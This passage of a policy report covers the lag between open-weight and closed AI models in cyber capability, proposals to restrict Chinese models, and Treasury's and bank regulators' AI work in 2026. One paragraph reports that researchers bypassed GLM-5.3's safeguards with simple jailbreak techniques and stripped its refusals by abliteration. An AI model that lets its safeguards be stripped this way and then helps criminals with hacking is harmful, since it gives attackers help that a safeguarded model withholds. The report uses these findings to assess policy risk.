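| Model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
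| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

A short task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page. On a simulated network, a model must also plan, keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes over many hours, and the open models did worse at that. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps of "The Last Ones", then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked persistence or the hacking skill for the next step.

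The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the simulated networks, the DeepSeek model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI gave this result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

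Epoch estimated that open models lag closed ones by four months, while CAISI estimated six to eight months for general ability. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the difference, because developers can prepare for public tests and CAISI gave weight to private ones. The estimates also depend on their dates, since the lag shrinks when someone releases a strong open model and grows with each new closed one.

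The most recent cyber figure comes from Epoch. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On that measure, the gap has not narrowed since the summer.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

NTIA wanted officials to treat the best closed models as an early warning of what open models would later be able to do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders of computer systems, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from the same month, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. If open models lag by four to seven months, comparable ones would appear between August and November 2026.

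Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model was so good at exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The two-week delay was a short version of the staged release that one commenter proposed to NTIA in 2024.

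Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on which evidence one uses. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's runs of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too small to be meaningful. But ExploitBench is one benchmark covering one browser, and Epoch's wider index places GLM-5.3 further back. If Barry counted from GLM-5.3's release, the model was at the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it gains if customers and officials distrust open ones.

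GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped. Closed models do this too, so the comparison between open and closed models may still be fair, but all the scores may overstate the models' skill. Memory cannot explain everything, because Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that read files from a visitor's computer.

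Fasano and colleagues make a much stronger case for a marginal risk from open weights than anything NTIA had in 2024. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by abliteration, a method of editing the weights directly, and the model could still do most of its ordinary tasks. If their results hold up, a criminal can get help from the open model that a closed one would refuse to give. NTIA's first comparison was between open and closed models. Defenders gain from the same abilities, and nobody has measured whether attackers gain more.

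Real attacks are harder to interpret. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describe a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This shows that someone used an open-weight model for serious crime. Judging the model's marginal risk would also require knowing whether the attacker could have succeeded with other tools, which the committee's account does not establish.

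### What the lag can predict

By the same arithmetic, open models would match the best closed models of September 2026 between January and April 2027. That includes any closed model that its developer gave the highest rating on its own scale for cyber danger. The forecast depends on several assumptions, some of which look shaky.

One assumption is that the lag between closed and open models will stay the same. UK AISI said its figures are not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives reasons why the lag could grow to as much as nine months. US officials have tightened rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American developers are also making it harder to train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice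 called distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose a model's reasoning, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. With a nine-month lag, the open equivalents would arrive in about June 2027.

However, Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that in November Moonshot produced a model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber material from the training data. If that is right, companies cannot rely on choosing training data carefully to keep hacking skills out of a model that is good at programming.

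The forecast also assumes that developers will keep publishing the weights of their best models. If they stop, open models could fall behind. Most of the leading open models now come from China, so continued publication depends partly on Beijing. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought Chinese rules might soon change as the models grew more powerful. The House committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

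A lag in hacking ability is weak evidence about a model's ability to help with weapons. According to Huxiu's summary, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%, but that kind of score does not show how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

The lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", gives officials only four to seven months to put a response into force. By late November, about three months after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published by Hindustan Times.

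### Proposals to restrict and to promote

NTIA had warned that American restrictions would do little about models published abroad. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Most 2026 proposals therefore concern who may use Chinese models and how to offer better alternatives.

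The most detailed proposal came on 20 November from the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, after a seven-month investigation. It would ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies must already exclude DeepSeek's technology.

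The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since companies can alter it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also argue that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. The ExploitBench comparison with Mythos Preview supports this, but Epoch's broader index does not.

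*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column for the legal site Lawfare, called the security case "a bit handwavy". The committee warned that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but that is true of any AI system. Some companies also take precautions. The delivery company DoorDash told the committee that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, and Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

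Uren supports the committee's recommendation to build American alternatives because he thinks firms will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models on price. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of Americans' usage of OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. This usage is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The committee found that US models were up to 30 times more expensive per token. But a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower total cost. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it cost between 53% less and 41% more than the US model.

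A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The administration has discussed a milder form of pressure, which would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters described this as a way to "name and shame" firms without going against the administration's dislike of regulation. Disclosure would partly fill a gap in NTIA's monitoring, since nobody knows how widely people use models they run on their own computers.

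These measures sort models by country of origin. A ban on Chinese models in government would cover even small, harmless models, and the bill to promote American models would encourage even powerful ones. Sorting by origin follows from the reasoning of the AI Action Plan, but it does not answer NTIA's question about how much harm a particular model adds.

Reuters reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. NTIA's scheme included no power to block models. Such a power could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights, but not a Chinese one such as Z.ai.

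Any licensing of weights would also raise the free-speech question that NTIA left to the courts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and advises Congress to include constitutional protections either way. These protections could slow a decision, which matters when the lag is only a few months.

Bills that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was still unclear at the start of December what the new majorities would do about AI.

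## What became of the finance and infrastructure findings

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, US officials called in the heads of the country's largest banks within hours. Treasury had been working since 2024 on the problems in its March 2024 report, and continued after the 2023 order was revoked. The work on power, water and the other infrastructure sectors depended much more on the order. It lost its deadlines and advisory board, and the agency in charge of it shrank.

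### Treasury's second report

In June 2024 Treasury invited public comment on AI in finance, and that December it published the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2024). The 2023 order had not asked for this report, so Trump's revocation of the order a few weeks after publication did not remove any requirement to produce it. Treasury linked only the March report to the order and presented the consultation as part of its own effort to follow the technology.

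The evidence was 103 comment letters from financial firms, technology companies, trade associations, consultants and consumer groups. Including consumer groups was an improvement on the March interviews, which had left them out, but the respondents were self-selected, and Treasury again mostly reported what "many" or "some" of them thought. The few figures came from surveys cited in the letters. In one, an IBM survey of 600 bank executives worldwide, 78% of institutions were using generative AI for at least one purpose, but only 8% reported a systematic approach across the whole business.

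The December report covered consumer protection and discrimination, which the March report had set aside. In lending, the risks to consumers are hard to separate from the benefits. Lenders can use machine learning to assess applicants from rent payments, utility bills or location data, so someone with no credit history may get a loan. But applicants may not know that the lender has this data, and the model may reject people because of their neighbourhood. Respondents wanted regulators to look for "less discriminatory alternatives", meaning models that do the same job with less biased results. Treasury suggested that regulators clarify how firms should assess such alternatives.

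Respondents again raised small firms' dependence on vendors, in more detail. Some doubted that a small bank could make a large AI company accept its standards, and many thought switching suppliers later would be costly. Respondents disagreed about remedies. A certification scheme would let a bank pick an approved product without testing it, but one respondent warned that a licensing requirement could leave the market with even fewer suppliers.

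Treasury went a little further than in March, when it had declined to say whether the rules had gaps. It now thought existing law might need strengthening. It also repeated the Financial Stability Oversight Council's call for Congress to make sure that financial regulators can examine the outside companies that serve the firms they supervise. The council is a body of federal regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. Treasury's other recommendations were mostly for more coordination, and it reminded firms to check that their AI systems comply with existing law.

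A short passage about a new "AI Executive Steering Group" turned out to matter more for the March report than any of these recommendations. Treasury was setting up the group with two existing bodies, a committee of financial regulators and the industry's Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, to address the issues identified in March.

### Six documents in early 2026

Fourteen months later, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* reported the end of a project by an "Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group". This group had the same two parent bodies and much the same purpose as the steering group, so this was probably the same project under a new name. The group had produced six documents, all of which Treasury planned to release during February 2026.

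The first two resources, a common vocabulary called the "AI Lexicon" and the finance version of the AI Risk Management Framework, came out on 19 February. The other four followed in March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026).

Treasury published and promoted the documents, but industry did much of the writing. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, a law-firm note, credits the lexicon to the industry council's oversight group and the framework to the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body. The American Bankers Association co-wrote the papers on fraud and identity. PNC, a large bank, worked with the council on data labelling.

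The framework has four parts: a questionnaire that establishes how far along a firm is in adopting AI, a table matching risks with controls, a user guide, and a reference guide to the aims of each control. The questionnaire addresses banks' complaint in 2024 that the general framework was hard to turn into firm-wide controls. A credit union that only rents a chatbot should not need the same controls as a bank that builds its own lending models. The director of the Cyber Risk Institute says in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector* that the guidance was tailored to different stages of adoption.

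The four later documents deal with narrower problems:

- **Identity.** Two papers, one for firms and one for policymakers, set out ten tactics that criminals use against identity checks, with countermeasures and a scale on which a firm can rate its own controls. More than 130 experts contributed, according to Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen AI fraud threat mitigation guidance*.
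- **Explainability.** This paper concentrates on generative AI and on what firms can do when a model cannot give reliable reasons for its output.
- **Data labels.** In 2024 banks had asked for something like the nutrition label on food, which would show what data a vendor had trained its model on. The new document recommends a structured way to describe and evaluate data quality.
- **Fraud.** This covers how criminals use AI, how to train staff, and how to respond to deepfakes.

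None of this is binding, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), another law-firm note, calls the first two documents "soft law" and predicts that examiners, auditors and contract negotiators will refer to them. A bank that ignores the framework may have to explain to an examiner what it does instead.

In its two announcements, Treasury presents the documents as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan and mentions neither the 2023 order nor the March 2024 report. The connection is still fairly well documented. All six subjects, including the unusual comparison with a nutrition label, come from the ten problems Treasury listed in March 2024, and in December 2024 the department said the steering group's job was to address that list. The Action Plan appeared in July 2025, so the project cannot have started with it.

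The table shows what had happened to each of the ten problems.

| Problem | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No common AI vocabulary | Done: lexicon published in February | U.S. Treasury |
| Risk framework too general for finance | Done: finance version published in February | U.S. Treasury |
| Unknown origin of training data | Done: proposed data label | ABA Banking Journal |
| Models that cannot explain outputs | Done: paper on practices and limits | ABA Banking Journal |
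| Weak digital identity checks | Done: papers for firms and policymakers | Biometric Update |
| Gap in fraud data | Begun: guidance exists, but firms still want more sharing | U.S. Treasury |
| Gap in capacity to build AI | Begun: documents aimed partly at small firms | U.S. Treasury |
| Differing approaches abroad | Begun: work continues at the Financial Stability Board | U.S. Treasury |
| Possible fragmentation of rules | Unknown whether Treasury drew up its planned map; firms still want consistent rules | U.S. Treasury |
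| Shortage of skilled staff | Unknown; Treasury had made no specific promise | U.S. Treasury |

"Done" here means that a document exists, whether or not banks have changed their practice. Some of the harder problems had seen little progress. U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) describes a roundtable on 27 April at which firms asked for many of the things that Treasury's interviewees had wanted in late 2023. They wanted regulators to help them share more information about cheque fraud, and legal protection when they share customers' personal details to catch criminals. Vendors were still adding AI to their products without telling the banks that used them. Firms also asked for a common classification of agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves), two months after the lexicon came out.

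The fraud-data gap is the clearest case. A paper on deepfakes helps a small bank train its staff, but the bank still has too few fraud records to train a model. Treasury improved its own defences, and in October 2024 it reported that machine learning had helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud and improper payments. Those defences protect the government's cheques but don't help small banks' customers.

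### The banks and Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held a short-notice meeting with the heads of several of the largest banks at Treasury's headquarters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*, they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive could not attend, but his bank was already one of the companies with access to Mythos.

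Treasury told CBS News that it belonged to a White House task force on the subject and planned further meetings with regulators and firms (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*). *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Bessent was partly concerned about the systems that carry money between banks, since an outage could stop banks from sending payments.

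Regulators consider all the banks at the meeting important to the whole financial system. Starting with them was sensible because their failure would do the most damage, but it created another gap between large and small banks. Banks with early access to the model can find flaws in their systems before criminals do, while the rest have to wait for others to find the flaws and for their vendors to fix them.

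The Federal Reserve also had no access to Mythos Preview for at least three months after it warned the banks, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), and in late July it was still unclear whether the Fed had gained any. Without access, a supervisor has to rely on the banks and the developer to learn what the model can do.

#### What the regulators changed

The formal rules lagged behind the warnings. On 17 April the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance on managing the risks of models. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion piece critical of the exclusion. Michelle Bowman, the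 Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected other risk-management practices to cover those systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

There is a fair argument for leaving the newest AI systems out. Guidance written for statistical models, such as those that score loan applications, fits a chatbot badly and might be worse than no guidance. But the omission left banks to work out for themselves how to control these systems in the same month that officials were warning them about one. According to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, regulators told Congress late in the year that the OCC had since released a framework for supervising banks' use of AI.

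The European Central Bank was stricter, ordering banks in July to fix their vulnerabilities to AI-assisted attacks by 31 October. The order covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Pape (2026) suggested in *ECB tells banks* that US regulators might eventually demand something similar.

That month the White House chose a voluntary route instead. It launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to find and repair software flaws faster, according to PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). If one bank finds a flaw in a widely used program, the others can learn of it before an attacker does. But Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that a bank sharing its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The report may later serve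 as proof that the bank knew about a problem and was slow to fix it. One answer would be incident reporting that does not punish those who report, which firms at Treasury's April roundtable had requested.

Regulators also hold lists of banks' weaknesses that would be useful to an attacker. In July the three main federal bank regulators agreed to protect the most sensitive material better, for example by reading it at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems. They also promised to tell affected banks of a serious breach within 72 hours where possible, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). The statement does not mention AI, though its timing suggests that officials were thinking about it.

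Late in 2026, Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some of its systems offline after an intruder got in, FedScoop reported. The bureau collects the suspicious-activity reports that Treasury considered using in 2024 for a shared pool of fraud data. FedScoop does not report that the intruder used AI, but the breach strengthens the case for caution about such a pool, because everything in it would be exposed at once.

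#### Did the 2024 report see it coming?

The findings held up in part. Treasury had warned that attackers using AI for "vulnerability discovery" could outpace patching, which fairly describes what frightened officials in 2026.

The report was weaker on scale. Many interviewees thought AI would, at least at first, help mainly with less sophisticated malware, and many saw most AI risks as ordinary software weaknesses. Mythos Preview also finds ordinary weaknesses, but it differs in how many it finds, how fast, and where. Anthropic claims that the model can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury had described an attacker probing one institution's network, whereas a flaw in shared software exposes thousands of institutions on the same day. Such a flaw raises a question of financial stability, which the March report had expressly left for later.

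The advice has held up better than the forecast. Independent identity checks, strict questions for vendors and quick patching are all still useful against a stronger attacker. But a bank that needs a month to install a patch safely cannot simply choose to do it in a day, and neither Treasury report addressed this problem.

### The other infrastructure sectors

The requirement to assess each sector every year ended on 20 January 2025, eight days before the second round was due. Agencies could still do the assessments, but because the government had kept the first round confidential, outsiders might not have heard about a second. Any assessment completed on time would have used a template that auditors had already found inadequate.

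The 2023 order had also required Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the department and infrastructure owners. The department did so in April 2024, and the members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. On the day Trump took office, the department's acting head dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which left the board empty. The dismissals do not seem to have been aimed at AI.

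Homeland Security's infrastructure guidelines are still voluntary because the revocation ended the instruction to make them mandatory, and Trump's later measures on advanced AI have used only voluntary arrangements.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency that had run the assessments and led the guidelines, has become smaller. Press reports in mid-2025 put the departures at about a thousand, close to a third of the staff. The President's budget for fiscal 2027, described in AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, would go further:

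| | Proposed for fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $2.49 billion | Down more than $385 million after transfers |
| Positions | 2,865 | Down 867, or 23% |
| Council management, stakeholder engagement, international affairs, chemical security | Nothing | Ended |

Some of the positions on the list were probably already vacant, so the number of positions probably exceeds the number of people in them. An executive at a security company told AFCEA that the proposal overlapped with offices that had already shrunk, and that presidents usually start with high figures before Congress settles the final numbers. The figures therefore show only what the administration wanted.

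Still, the choice of offices matters for the AI work. The sector agencies consulted companies through industry councils for the first assessments, and CISA needs staff to keep such contacts going. Without those contacts, the agency could still publish guidance, but it would know less about how a water company or a hospital uses AI.

In the AI Action Plan, the administration replaced the assessments with information sharing. It proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by Homeland Security with CAISI and the White House's cyber director, to share information about AI-related threats across the infrastructure sectors. It also recommended guidance for companies on weaknesses specific to AI. Banks have long had a similar centre for cyber threats, and their experience suggests that such centres can work.

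A sharing centre, though, passes on what somebody has already noticed, so it helps most against attackers who reuse a method. In a sector assessment, operators look for problems in advance, including failures that involve no attacker. The first round of assessments did this badly, and the plan did not propose improving them.

### Why the finance work lasted

Treasury and the banks were already used to working together. In 2023 the department had set up a similar group on cloud computing, whose private members helped it find people to interview for the AI report. In 2026 it used the same method for the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption, according to FedScoop's *New Treasury task force will help financial sector prepare for quantum transition*. Many of the people doing the work stayed the same after the administration changed. The chair of the industry council, who welcomed the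 quantum task force, is an executive at PNC, the bank that helped write the data label and whose chief executive sat on the AI group.

This is probably the best of the explanations, but partnership alone is not enough. The other sectors had councils too, and nearly all of those that the auditors questioned had been consulted. The banks also had money, specialist staff and a strong reason to take part, since they are examined regularly and want to know in advance what examiners will accept. Most water utilities have none of these. Banks could write the documents themselves, while the other sectors relied on CISA.

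Treasury's documents suited an administration that dislikes regulation, and the department advertised them as practical tools "rather than prescriptive requirements". Their voluntary status does not fully explain what became of them, because Homeland Security's guidelines were voluntary too. But the 2023 order had pointed towards making those guidelines mandatory, so they were easier to see as the start of regulation than Treasury's lexicon, which gave banks less to fear.

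Politics affected CISA and Treasury very differently. The budget accuses the CISA offices it would close of belonging to a "censorship industrial complex" that targeted Americans for their speech and the President himself. The dispute is over CISA's work on disinformation, but its AI work seems to have suffered along with the rest. Treasury faced no similar hostility. AI in finance did become a political subject, but both parties were worried about it when Bessent testified in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*).

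That may change in January, when Democrats take control of the House. At the House hearing late in the year, Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused regulators of neglecting cyber threats and promised that things would be different then.
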